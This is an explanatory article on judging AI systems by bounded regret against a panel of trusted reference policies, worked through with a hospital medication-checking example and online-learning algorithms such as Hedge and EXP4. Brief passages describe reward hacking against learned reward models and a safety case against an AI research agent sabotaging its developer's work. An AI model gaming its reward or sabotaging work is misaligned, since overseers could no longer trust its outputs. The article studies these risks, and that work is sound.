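# Defining Acceptable AI Behaviour as Bounded Regret Against a Panel of Reference Policies

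## What does it mean to judge an AI by its regret against reference policies?

People who set a standard for an AI system's behaviour can write absolute rules for what the system must and must not do. They can also pick several ways of doing the job that people already trust and require the system to do almost as well as the best of them. Bounded regret is the mathematical form of this second approach. It comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies programs that make a series of decisions and get feedback as they go. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have used it to state what a safe system would have to achieve.

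Suppose a hospital wants a software assistant to check medication orders. The assistant either approves each order or holds it for review, and it errs when it approves a dangerous order or holds a harmless one. The hospital already has three ways to check orders: a senior pharmacist, a written rulebook that a clerk can apply mechanically, and an older program. It runs all three alongside the new assistant on the same 1,000 orders, and a later audit determines which decisions were right. The pharmacist makes 12 errors, the rulebook 20, the older program 15 and the new assistant 14. The hospital decided beforehand to tolerate up to 5 more errors than the best existing checker made, so the assistant passes, since 14 ≤ 12 + 5.

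A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. A person can count as one, because the pharmacist would give some verdict on any order. The trusted policies are the reference policies, and together they make up the panel, which learning theorists call the comparator class. Loss measures how badly a step went. Here an error has a loss of 1 and a correct verdict has a loss of 0. Regret is the AI's total loss minus the total loss of a reference policy, usually the best on the panel. The assistant's regret is 14 − 12 = 2. If it had made 9 errors, its regret would have been −3.

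The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the quantity now called regret in 1951, for single decisions, and James Hannan extended it to repeated games in 1957. Orabona (2019) recounts in the textbook *Online Learning* that Savage disliked the name "regret", which he found "charged with emotion" and likely to make readers think that the loss always becomes known. His second worry was justified, since a hospital that stops running the pharmacist alongside the assistant no longer knows its regret.

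### The criterion and its variants

For a panel of N reference policies π₁, …, π_N, the general criterion reads:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\text{AI}) \;\le\; \min_{1 \le i \le N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_i) \;+\; B(T)$$

Here ℓ_t is the loss at step t, T is the number of steps, and the regret bound B(T) is the largest shortfall the standard permits over T steps. In the hospital example, T is 1,000 and B(1,000) is 5.

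How B grows with T matters a good deal. If B grows in proportion to T, the assistant may make 5 extra errors in every 1,000 orders indefinitely, or 500 over 100,000 orders. If B grows with the square root of T from the same starting point, the allowance over 100,000 orders is only 50, and the permitted excess per order falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Theorists call this second kind of regret sublinear. Orabona calls an algorithm "no-regret" when its average regret per step goes to zero or below. The name is slightly misleading, since the algorithm's total regret may keep rising.

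Whoever applies the formula must choose how to measure loss. Suppose the pharmacist's 12 errors were all trivial, but one of the assistant's 14 was approving a tenfold overdose. If every error counts as 1, the assistant's regret is 2. If the hospital instead gives the overdose a weight of 50, the assistant's total becomes 63 and its regret 51, so it fails badly.

The result also depends on which benchmark we take from the panel. The minimum is the usual choice and the strictest of the common ones. Suppose a worse assistant makes 18 errors, with the same tolerance of 5. It fails against the best member, where the limit is 17. It passes against the average of the two safest members (13.5), where the limit is 18.5, and against the average of the whole panel (about 15.7), where the limit is about 20.7. Oddly, when the benchmark is the whole-panel average, adding a bad member makes the test easier.

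A limit on total regret also does little to control when errors happen. The assistant could make all 14 of its errors in a single night shift of 100 orders, during which the pharmacist made one, and still pass. A limit on each shift, or each episode in learning theory, would catch this. A limit on each step is stricter still. If the assistant may never err on an order the pharmacist got right, it fails with 14 errors to the pharmacist's 12, because at least two of the 14 must be on orders the pharmacist got right.

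Chance also affects whether an assistant stays within a fixed limit. An assistant that errs on each order with an independent probability of 1.4% makes 14 errors in expectation over 1,000 orders, which is below a limit of 17. Yet it will make 18 or more in about one in six such runs. A hospital that cares about the run it actually gets will want a bound that holds with high probability. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this type, using the optimal policy in place of a panel. With a stated probability, the learned policy's expected harm exceeds the optimal policy's by at most a given amount. The paper first bounds regret on a combined score, outcomes minus weighted harm. It then bounds harm in a separate theorem, with the extra assumption that in most situations the best action is clearly better than the second best. The separate theorem matters because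 a policy can have small regret on the combined score and still cause extra harm that better outcomes offset.

### Other ways to specify safe behaviour

The most common alternative in machine learning is to train the system to maximise a numerical reward. When nobody can write down the true reward, developers train a second model to estimate it from data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes a failure called error-regret mismatch, in which the estimate is highly accurate on the training data but the policy that maximises it has large regret under the true reward. For instance, a checker trained to maximise a model's estimate of nurses' approval might end up raising hardly any alarms. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising a proxy for the true reward leaves the system worse, by the true reward, than a base policy. It proposes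 keeping the trained policy close to a reference policy, with a tighter constraint when the proxy is less correlated with the true reward. Reference policies therefore have a role in reward maximisation too. A regret bound requires less than a maximum, so an assistant with 17 errors meets the hospital's standard as fully as one with 7. But it does require an accurate count of errors, and a faulty audit would undermine it just as a faulty reward model undermines training.

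Fixed constraints are another option. *PolicyAlign* (2026) starts from a written safety policy, such as a usage guideline or a regulation, and treats any response outside the set it permits as a violation. However, nobody can observe this set directly, and compiling it by hand is expensive. The hospital has a further problem, because an assistant that followed the rulebook to the letter would make the rulebook's 20 errors and fail the comparative test. The advantage of constraints is that they can prohibit an action outright. If the hospital wants no lethal drug combination approved under any circumstances, a bound on total errors will not ensure that, and the hospital has to add the prohibition separately.

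An absolute limit on risk does not depend on the panel. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. They then test whether the resulting language model's harm score stays within a limit, with high confidence. They tried the method on three small language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the hospital, the result would depend on where the limit was set. At 10 errors per 1,000 orders, the new assistant fails, but so do the pharmacist, the rulebook and the old software, which leaves the hospital with no acceptable checker. At 25, even an assistant that makes twice as many errors as the pharmacist passes. The relative standard has the opposite weakness, because it does not limit the absolute number of errors. In a month of unusually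 difficult orders, the pharmacist might make 40 errors and the assistant 44, and the assistant would pass.

These approaches can be combined. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), for example, proves sublinear regret for a learning method that also satisfies a safety constraint.

### Why a relative standard attracts people

Much of the appeal is that nobody has to write a complete theory of good medication checking, let alone of good behaviour in general. The panel supplies that knowledge, and people need only recognise errors afterwards, which is often easier than stating in advance how to avoid them.

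The comparison also corrects for difficulty. Orabona introduces regret with a guessing game in which an opponent draws numbers between 0 and 1 and the player's loss is the squared distance between guess and number. Even a player who knows the opponent's distribution has an expected loss each round of at least its variance. For uniform numbers, that is one twelfth per round, or about 83 over 1,000 rounds. A player with a total loss of 85 has done almost as well as anyone could expect to, but the same loss would be very poor against an opponent who always picks the same number. Subtracting the loss of the best fixed guess separates the player's mistakes from the difficulty of the game. The subtraction still makes sense when the numbers follow no distribution, which is why online learning can do without assumptions about where its data come from.

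The standard is also always possible to meet, because the best member of the panel meets it. An assistant that copied the pharmacist, for example, would have zero regret. The hospital cannot know beforehand that the pharmacist will do best, but there are online learning algorithms that get close to the best member without that knowledge. This advantage is limited, though, because the standard is only as good as the people and programs on the panel.

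### Christiano's online guarantees

Paul Christiano, who has a PhD in learning theory (Filan, 2021), made the case for this way of thinking in alignment research in his Arbital essay *Online guarantees and AI control*. He wanted to examine claims of the form "if we had an AI that could do X well, we could build one that does Y well" before any such AI existed, so he needed a precise definition of "well". Taking prediction as his example of X, he proposed to fix a comparison class of predictors and require the AI to predict as well as the best of them.

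Christiano distinguished two forms of the requirement. A batch guarantee covers new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. An online guarantee covers any sequence of cases, and requires the total quality of the AI's predictions to come close to that of the best fixed predictor in the class. He preferred the online form because it is almost as easy to attain and far easier to use, since the cases a real system handles rarely come from the distribution it was trained on. A checker trained on spring orders has no batch guarantee for orders placed during a winter flu wave. An online guarantee covers those orders too, as long as the audits continue and the assistant keeps learning from them.

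How large the regret has to be depends on feedback. In the hospital, the audit reveals the right verdict on each order, and so shows how every policy would have done, including those not in charge. Learning theory calls this full information. Regret is then "small" in Christiano's sense, growing with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. If the policies chose treatments instead, the hospital would see only how the patient fared on the treatment given. Under such bandit feedback, a good policy may go unnoticed until somebody tries it, and regret becomes "large", in general growing in proportion to the number of policies. Going from a thousand policies to a million doubles the "small" regret and multiplies the "large" regret by a thousand.

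The difference matters because Christiano wanted classes that contain human beings. A superhuman predictor, in his sense, does as well as the best strategy that any living person could carry out. If each of eight billion people counts as one policy, the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies is only about 33, so including everyone adds little regret when the learner has full information. The computation required is a separate question, and efficient algorithms do not go through the policies one by one. With bandit feedback, the learner might have to try people out individually. A person who sees billions of images and the correct labels for a few thousand will use all of them, so an AI that keeps up with people must also learn from unlabelled data. It still needs some labels, and Christiano was sceptical of schemes that train a system on questions people can answer and then rely on it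 for questions they cannot.

He did not think the guarantee was sufficient. A predictor could match humans overall while far surpassing them on some trivial detail. Its successes on that detail could offset completely wrong predictions on important decisions, keeping its total level with the humans'. The hospital's figures allow this. If the pharmacist's 12 errors are all slips on routine orders and the assistant avoids them all, it can approve 17 dangerous orders and still pass.

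Christiano proposed fixing this by adding modifications of the AI to the comparison class, such as a human who can consult the AI but uses ordinary judgement for important decisions. The hospital could add a similar team to its panel, one that accepts the assistant's verdict on routine orders and the pharmacist's on high-risk drugs. On the same figures, that team makes no errors, so the limit drops to 5 and the assistant fails with its 17 dangerous approvals. Christiano called the approach "unsatisfying", and it does seem to depend on someone thinking of the right modification.

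Christiano returned to regret bounds in *low stakes alignment* (2021), this time with an ideal aligned model as the reference. Over T decisions, the system's total utility should be within O(ρk√T) of what that model would achieve, where ρ is the most that any single decision can lose and k is the number of steps before the system can learn from new data. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, then ignoring the constant, the permitted loss is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and 10,000 over a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. The bound is meaningful only if ρk is small relative to the total value at stake, which is what "low stakes" refers to. Christiano acknowledged a gap in the mathematics. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, has a proven √T bound for convex losses, where any local minimum is also the global one, but the losses of neural networks are not convex,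 and he offered only a heuristic argument for them.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work inside the company. Training through debate, in which AI systems dispute an answer before a judge, is meant to keep the share of wrong outputs low. Continued training during deployment, backed by a regret bound, is meant to stop that share from drifting above a limit ε. A separate argument must then show that errors at rate ε cannot add up to a disaster, so the sketch combines a relative guarantee with an absolute one. It assumes a sealed data centre that the developer regularly resets, and Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong argument of this kind is possible yet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of them work,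 acknowledges the remaining gap in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda. Online training gives only an average-case bound, so single errors can still occur. The institute also asks whether an AI that may decline to answer can keep its overall regret bounded relative to the human.

### Questions the criterion raises

The hospital's calculation assumed that an assistant can stay within 5 errors of the best checker even when nobody knows which checker that is. It left open whether the hospital can require a closer match with the pharmacist than with the rulebook, and who belongs on the panel. The choice of panel matters because without the pharmacist the limit rises from 17 errors to 20, though no patient is any safer. The calculation also treated the 1,000 orders as fixed, but doctors who come to rely on the assistant may enter their orders less carefully. *Experts with Lower-Bounded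 Loss Feedback* (2020) observes that regret has a much clearer meaning when the losses are fixed in advance than when their source can react to the learner.

An approved overdose counts as only one of the 14 errors, even though it may kill a patient. It is also unclear whether an assistant would be acceptable if it matched the pharmacist's total by doing things no pharmacist would do. Someone might tamper with the rulebook, or new drugs might make the checker that did best last year the worst this year. And if the pharmacist eventually stops checking every order, which is presumably why the hospital wanted the software, the 12 on the right-hand side of the inequality becomes an estimate.

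## How can a learner do nearly as well as the best policy on the panel?

When the hospital switches on its new assistant, nobody knows which of the three existing checkers will be best. Suppose the assistant has no medical knowledge. For each order, it copies the verdict of the pharmacist, the rulebook or the older program, and the audit reveals which was right before the next order arrives. Learning theorists call this problem prediction with expert advice, and the "experts" here are the reference policies. Its solution lets a program with no skill of its own do nearly as well as the best policy on its panel.

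### Why copying the current leader fails

Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the obvious method, copying whichever checker has made the fewest errors so far, can fail completely. This rule is known as follow the leader. Suppose the panel has only the pharmacist and the rulebook, and ties go to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist errs on every odd-numbered order and the rulebook on every even-numbered one, the assistant always copies the checker about to err. Over 1,000 orders, each checker makes 500 errors and the assistant makes 1,000. Breaking ties with a coin toss only reduces the assistant's errors to about 750.

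A cleverer rule does not help if it is deterministic. Such a rule always makes the same choice after the same history, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict which checker the assistant will copy, and make that checker err while the others get the order right. The assistant then errs on every order, but because only one checker errs each time, at least one checker errs on no more than half of them. Regret is therefore at least half the number of orders. To avoid this, the assistant has to choose at random, so that the opponent cannot predict which checker it will copy, even knowing the probabilities.

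Real medication orders come from patients, not an opponent. If each checker had a fixed error rate and its errors were independent from one order to the next, copying the leader would work very well. The rule's expected excess errors over the checker with the lowest error rate would stay below a constant, however many orders arrived. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) sets this result as an exercise. Randomising protects a hospital that cannot be sure these conditions hold.

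### The Hedge algorithm

The standard solution is an algorithm called Hedge, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the method, and Vovk did so independently, according to Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*. It works as follows:

1. Give every policy a weight of 1.
2. Draw one policy at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and follow it.
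3. Observe the loss of every policy, including those not followed, and multiply each policy's weight by exp(−η × loss).
4. Go back to step 2.

The number η (eta) is the learning rate, which controls how sharply the algorithm reacts to a loss. To make the arithmetic easy, set η to 0.69, so that every error halves a checker's weight. Four orders might then go like this, with the figures in the order pharmacist, rulebook, older program:

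| Order | Chance of copying each checker | Who errs | Expected loss | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | rulebook | 0.33 | 1, 1/2, 1 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | older program | 0.40 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | rulebook and older program | 0.50 | 1, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | pharmacist | 0.67 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

The assistant's expected loss is 1.9 errors and the pharmacist's total is 1, so the expected regret is 0.9. The pharmacist had made no errors before the fourth order, so follow the leader would have copied the pharmacist's mistake on that order with certainty, for a loss of 1. Hedge's expected loss on the same order was two thirds. After the error, the pharmacist still has half of the total weight.

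The starting weights can differ, so a hospital could give the pharmacist a higher one. But keeping the assistant within a near-constant distance of one trusted policy requires a modified algorithm, such as the one Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) propose in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*.

### Why it works

The proof follows a single quantity, the total weight W of all N policies. It assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1. At the start W equals N. At step t, let p_i be the probability of following policy i, let ℓ_i be that policy's loss, and let m_t be the learner's expected loss, which is the average of the ℓ_i under these probabilities. The update multiplies the total weight by the average of exp(−ηℓ_i):

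$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i} \;\le\; e^{-\eta m_t + \eta^2/8}$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any random quantity between 0 and 1. Multiplying these ratios over all T steps shows that the final weight W_T is at most N·exp(−ηM + η²T/8), where M is the learner's total expected loss.

The final weight also has a floor. It includes the weight of the best policy, and if that policy's total loss is L*, its weight is exp(−ηL*). So

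$$e^{-\eta L^*} \;\le\; N\, e^{-\eta M + \eta^2 T/8}$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by η and rearranging gives the regret bound:

$$M - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

Whenever the learner's expected loss is large, the total weight must shrink a lot, but it can never fall below the weight of the best policy. The learner therefore can't do much worse than the best policy, because its losses would then push the total below that weight.

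The first term is the cost of reacting too slowly, because a small η takes a long time to move weight away from bad policies. The second is the cost of overreacting. They balance when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

$$M - L^* \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

With 4 policies and 10,000 steps, this comes to about 83 units of excess loss, or 0.8% of the steps. On the alternating orders where follow the leader had a regret of 500, Hedge tuned for 1,000 steps has an expected regret of about 9.

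Hedge can actually incur the regret in the second term. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives a sequence in which two policies keep swapping the lead, and shows that over every four steps the better policy loses 2 units and Hedge loses slightly more. For small η the difference is about η/2 per four steps, or η/8 per step, which is the rate the bound allows. With a fixed η, regret on this sequence therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the hospital tuned η for two checkers and 1,000 orders but kept it for a million, regret on such a sequence would reach about 9,300. Tuning η for a million orders would limit regret to 589.

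So the hospital needs either to know T or to lower η as it goes. Seldin describes restarting Hedge each time the number of steps doubles, which makes the bound up to 3.4 times the original. A smoother fix is to shrink η in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. This guarantees regret of at most √(T ln N), which for 4 policies and 10,000 steps is 118, compared with 83 under the original bound.

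### What the hospital can promise

With three checkers and 1,000 orders, the bound is about 23 errors. The hospital's standard allowed 5.

The bound is this loose partly because it covers panels on which even the best member errs constantly. The pharmacist made only 12 errors, and Gravin and colleagues note that much lower regret is possible when people know beforehand that the best policy's loss will be small. A lemma in Seldin's textbook shows by how much. It replaces the term ηT/8 with one that depends on the learner's own loss, and for losses between 0 and 1 it implies

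$$M\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{2}\right) \;\le\; L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}$$

If L* is 12, N is 3 and η is 0.35, then M is at most 18.4. The assistant can therefore expect to make at most about 6 more errors than the pharmacist's 12, which is slightly above the hospital's tolerance of 5. Choosing that η also required someone to guess in advance that the best checker would make around a dozen errors. To guarantee that the standard is met, the hospital needs either an assistant with some skill of its own or a looser tolerance.

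These bounds are also on expected loss, and the actual loss varies with the random draws. By a standard concentration inequality, there is at most a 1% chance that the loss over 10,000 steps exceeds its expected value by more than about 152, which is larger than the 83 in the bound itself.

### What a larger panel costs

If the panel grows from 4 policies to a million, the bound over 10,000 steps rises from 83 to 263, so making the panel 250,000 times as large only slightly more than triples the permitted excess. For Christiano's class of all eight billion living people, the bound would be about 338. The bound grows this slowly because, in the proof, the best policy starts with only 1/N of the total weight, but its share can grow exponentially while the others err, so it needs time proportional to ln N to catch up.

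Hedge updates a weight for every policy at every step, so its work grows in proportion to N even though its regret does not. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) gave the learner an oracle, a subroutine that instantly returns the best policy for any record of past steps. With it, the computing time needed to bring average regret below a given level falls from the order of N to the order of √N, and they proved that no algorithm can do better in general. For a million policies, that is roughly a thousand units of work instead of a million. An ordinary learner whose data all come from one fixed distribution needs time of order ln N with the same oracle. Much faster algorithms exist for panels with a convenient mathematical structure, such as the possible routes through a road network with additive travel times.

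None of this accounts for the time and computation needed to run the policies. A program can evaluate a million variants of a rulebook on each order, but a hospital can have only a few pharmacists check it.

### Why no learner can do much better

Suppose that every policy's loss at every step is decided by a fair coin toss. No learner can predict the tosses, so any learner's expected loss over T steps is T/2. The luckiest of the N policies, identified in hindsight, does better. Over 10,000 steps, the luckiest of 4 policies finishes about 51 below the average loss, and the luckiest of a million about 243 below. This gap is the learner's expected regret, even though the learner has made no mistake. As T and N grow, the gap approaches √(T ln N / 2), which is exactly Hedge's upper bound. Seldin calls it extremely rare for bounds to match down to the constant.

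For small panels, Hedge's bound is higher than the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, solved the game for five policies and a known number of steps. The smallest guaranteed regret approaches 0.69√T, compared with Hedge's bound of 0.90√T. Earlier results give 0.63√T for four policies, which is 63 units over 10,000 steps, compared with 83 for Hedge. For three policies they give 0.53√T, so no rule for choosing among the hospital's three checkers can guarantee much fewer than 17 extra errors over 1,000 orders without assumptions about the orders or the checkers.

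Gravin and colleagues showed that the strongest opponent gives every policy the same expected loss at each step, so all learners do equally well against it. Regret then rises only when the leading policies are tied, so the opponent tries to cause as many ties as possible. With up to four policies, one optimal method is to rank them by their record so far and toss a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones will be right. Gravin and colleagues conjectured that this works for panels of any size. The conjecture fails at five, where the best opponent instead tosses the coin between the first- and third-ranked policies and the other three. Calder and Drenska (2026) prove in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that from six policies upwards no fixed pattern of ranks is optimal at every point in the game. They also confirm that √(T ln N / 2) is the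 right leading-order value as the panel grows. A panel with one clearly superior member is very different from this worst case, and Hedge will usually do far better on it than the bound requires.

### When the learner sees only the result of its own choice

Step 3 of Hedge needs the loss of every policy. Hu and colleagues argue that such full information is the natural assumption in many safety-critical fields, such as finance, where anyone can look up what each asset returned. But when the policies choose treatments, the hospital sees only the outcome of the treatment given, which is called bandit feedback.

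The standard algorithm for this case is EXP4, short for "exponential exploration-exploitation with expert advice". Suppose N policies each recommend one of K treatments. Like Hedge, EXP4 keeps a weight for each policy. It chooses each treatment with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the policies that recommend it. After seeing the outcome, it estimates the loss of every treatment. For the chosen treatment, it divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that treatment. For every other treatment, the estimate is zero. It then assigns each policy the estimated loss of the treatment it recommended, and updates the weights as before.

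Say that drug B has a 20% chance of selection and would certainly fail, with a loss of 1. One time in five, EXP4 gives the drug, sees the failure and records a loss of 5. Four times in five it gives something else and records 0 for drug B. The average is 1, which is correct, but the individual entries are wildly noisy. In the proof of Hedge's bound this noise enters through the average squared loss. With full information that average is at most 1, but for EXP4's estimates it can be as large as K. Seldin's version of the proof then gives

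$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}$$

and the best choice of η makes this √(2TK ln N).

For a million policies, 10 treatments and 10,000 patients, the bound is about 1,660, against 263 with full information. A factor of two in that gap comes from a cruder step in the proof. The remaining factor of √10, or about 3.2, comes from seeing one outcome instead of ten. The hospital would need 400,000 patients to bring the permitted excess per patient down to the full-information figure of 2.6%.

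EXP4 still does better than testing each policy separately, because one patient's outcome is evidence about every policy that recommended the same drug. *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) points out that separate testing, which ignores what the policies recommend, gives a regret of order √(TN). With a million policies and 10,000 patients, that is 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything.

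Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) showed in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the best achievable regret is of order √(TK ln(N/K)), slightly below EXP4's bound. Their proof divides the policies into about K/2 groups, each with two treatments of its own. One policy in one group is right slightly more than half the time, and all the others are guessing. Trying a treatment from one group gives no information about the other groups, so the learner has to test the groups separately, and each test takes many patients because the good policy's advantage is so small.

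Under bandit feedback, regret therefore depends mainly on the number of available actions. Christiano's "large" regret arises when every policy proposes something different, because the number of steps needed to bring average regret down to a given level then grows in proportion to N. A drug formulary might offer ten options for a condition, but an AI that writes free text has an astronomical number of possible outputs. Two advisers will rarely propose the same one, so an overseer who can score only the text the AI produced learns very little about the rest of the panel.

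### What the guarantee assumes

Hedge's guarantee does not depend on a statistical model of the world. The same proof holds whether the losses follow a trend, a cycle or the plan of an opponent who knows the algorithm.

Losses do need a known range. The bounds Hartline gives are proportional to the largest loss possible in one step. If the hospital counts an overdose as 50 ordinary errors, as in the earlier example, Hedge's bound for three checkers and 1,000 orders rises from 23 to about 1,170, or more than one ordinary error per order. For an irreversible mistake, perhaps no finite range is adequate.

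The audit also has to be accurate. If it regularly misses one kind of overdose, the checker that approves those overdoses gains weight. The proof still holds, but it only bounds regret over the errors the audit catches.

Finally, the situations must not depend on the AI's choices. In Seldin's version of the game, every policy's loss at every step is fixed before the first move, and Hartline describes the setting as stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round. The inequality for Hedge still holds if an opponent reacts to the learner's past choices, because the proof takes the losses one step at a time. But L* would then count the pharmacist's errors on orders that doctors wrote while relying on the assistant, and the pharmacist working alone might have received quite different orders.

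## Can it also be kept from falling far behind one trusted policy?

A hospital may care more about one checker than about the others. Hedge's bound allows an assistant to make 23 more errors than the pharmacist over 1,000 orders, which is hard to defend if the pharmacist's verdict is the accepted standard of care. The hospital might prefer an assistant that makes hardly any more errors than the pharmacist, even if the bound against the rest of the panel is looser. The pharmacist is then the baseline policy.

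Hedge can fall behind a trusted policy even in easy cases. When the pharmacist and the rulebook err alternately, Hedge makes about 9 more errors over 1,000 orders than either of them, so tossing a coin between them would have been better. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) explains that this happens because after each error Hedge moves some weight to the other checker, which errs next. A lower learning rate shrinks this loss but slows learning. The paper proves that for Hedge and similar algorithms, regret to the best policy multiplied by regret to the panel's average is at least of order T in the worst case. If such an algorithm always stays within a constant of the average, it can fall behind the best policy by an amount proportional to the number of orders.

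### Phased Aggression

Even-Dar and colleagues escaped this trade-off with an algorithm they named Phased Aggression. It plays a mixture of a learner, such as Hedge, and the baseline:

$$\alpha \times \text{learner} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{baseline}$$

Here α is the probability of following the learner on a given order. Let R be the learner's own regret bound, which for three checkers and 1,000 orders is 24 after rounding up. The algorithm then runs in phases:

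1. Set α to 1/R and start the learner from scratch.
2. Play the mixture until some policy on the panel has beaten the baseline by 2R since the phase began.
3. Double α, reset the learner and start a new phase.
4. When doubling would take α to 1 or above, follow the learner alone from then on.

In the first phase, Hedge can fall at most 24 errors behind the pharmacist. The assistant follows Hedge on only one order in 24, so it loses at most 1 error in expectation. The phase ends only if some checker beats the pharmacist by 48. Hedge must be within 24 errors of that checker, so it has beaten the pharmacist by at least 24, and the assistant's share of that lead is at least 1 error. The second phase puts 2 errors at risk, but the assistant has already banked 1 of them. The same arithmetic carries through to the end:

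| Phase | α | Most the phase can lose to the pharmacist | Least already banked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/24 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/24 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4/24 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8/24 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 16/24 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 24 | 31 |

Whenever the run stops, the assistant's expected errors exceed the pharmacist's by at most 1. Its regret to the best policy is at most 2R(log₂ R + 1). Over 1,000 orders that allows about 268 extra errors, a very weak guarantee. Over a million orders it allows about 15,600, or 1.6% of orders, compared with 741 for Hedge alone. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because Even-Dar and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with regret of order √T to the best policy must sometimes have regret of order √T to the average.

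On the hospital's original figures, the pharmacist made 12 errors, so no checker could lead by the 48 needed to end the first phase. The assistant would stay in that phase and copy the pharmacist on at least 96% of orders, and its expected errors would be at most 13, well inside the limit of 17. If the pharmacist had made 50 errors and the rulebook 10, the lead of 40 would still be too small to end the first phase. The assistant would then make about 49 errors, because the method keeps it close to whichever policy the hospital chose, even a poor one.

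The baseline can also be a fixed mixture, such as an even split between the pharmacist and the older program, but no algorithm can give this protection to any two policies at once. On a panel of two, staying within a constant of each would mean staying within a constant of the better one, which the √T lower bound rules out.

### When the number of steps is unknown

Phased Aggression needs R in advance, and R depends on how many orders will arrive. COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm by Hu and colleagues, removes this requirement. It starts with a regret budget of 2 and at least doubles the budget whenever Hedge's observed regret exceeds it. Each new budget begins a stage with its own sequence of phases and a small α. There are about log T stages, and each adds regret of order log T at most, so total regret to the baseline is of order log² T.

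This is more than a constant. At 10,000 steps, ignoring the constants in the bounds, the square of the natural logarithm is about 85, hardly better than the square root, which is 100. The advantage appears on longer runs, such as a billion steps, where the two figures are about 430 and 31,600.

Hu and colleagues tested COMPASS-Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, with a fund that tracks the index as the baseline. The algorithm stayed close to the fund and also kept up with Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight. Ordinary Hedge fell well behind both.

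The guarantee against the baseline holds in any environment, but the √T guarantee against the best policy needs an assumption that Hu and colleagues call controlled adaptivity. This assumption limits how strongly the environment reacts to what has happened so far. Each step has a largest difference that any two possible histories could make to an action's expected loss, and over any n consecutive steps these differences must add up to at most a constant times √n.

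Suppose doctors who rely on the assistant write their orders less carefully, which makes each checker 5 percentage points more likely to err. Over 10,000 orders the differences add up to 500, but the allowance is only 100 if the constant is 1. A larger constant only postpones the problem, because the total from a lasting effect of fixed size grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds any multiple of √n. The assumption covers environments that react briefly or more and more weakly, but not a permanent change in the doctors' habits. The baseline guarantee needs no such limit because, like Hedge's, it counts errors only on the orders that actually arrived.

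### When the learner sees only the treatment it gave

All of this assumes full information. Under bandit feedback, the algorithm sees only the outcome of the action it takes, as when the policies choose treatments. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proved that if an algorithm's worst-case regret to one of K actions is B, its worst-case regret to some other action is at least of order TK/B. Constant regret to one action therefore means regret proportional to T against another. For 10 drugs, 10,000 patients and a B of 10, TK/B is 10,000, which equals the number of patients.

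A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the baseline gives every patient the standard drug, and a new drug's success rate differs from the standard drug's by a small gap g. The hospital needs to try the new drug on about 1/g² patients to tell which is better. If the new drug is worse, the hospital loses about g × 1/g² = 1/g successes in those trials. A hospital that will lose at most 10 successes therefore cannot detect gaps much below 1/10. If the new drug is better by slightly less than that, the hospital never finds out, and over 10,000 patients it misses nearly 1,000 successes. If nine new drugs share the same limit of 10 lost successes, the hospital misses about nine times as many. Under full information the hospital avoids this problem, because it can see the alternatives' results without using them.

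Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, avoided the result by assuming that the baseline takes every action with probability at least δ. They proved that a version of Phased Aggression then has expected regret of at most 1 against the baseline and of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors, against every other strategy. Following the baseline provides information about the alternatives without adding to the regret against it, because the baseline incurs the same expected losses.

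The algorithm estimates losses as EXP4 does, and these estimates can become very large when the action taken had a tiny probability. The weight on the baseline keeps that probability from getting too small until the final phase, when the algorithm stops using the baseline and an ordinary bandit bound applies.

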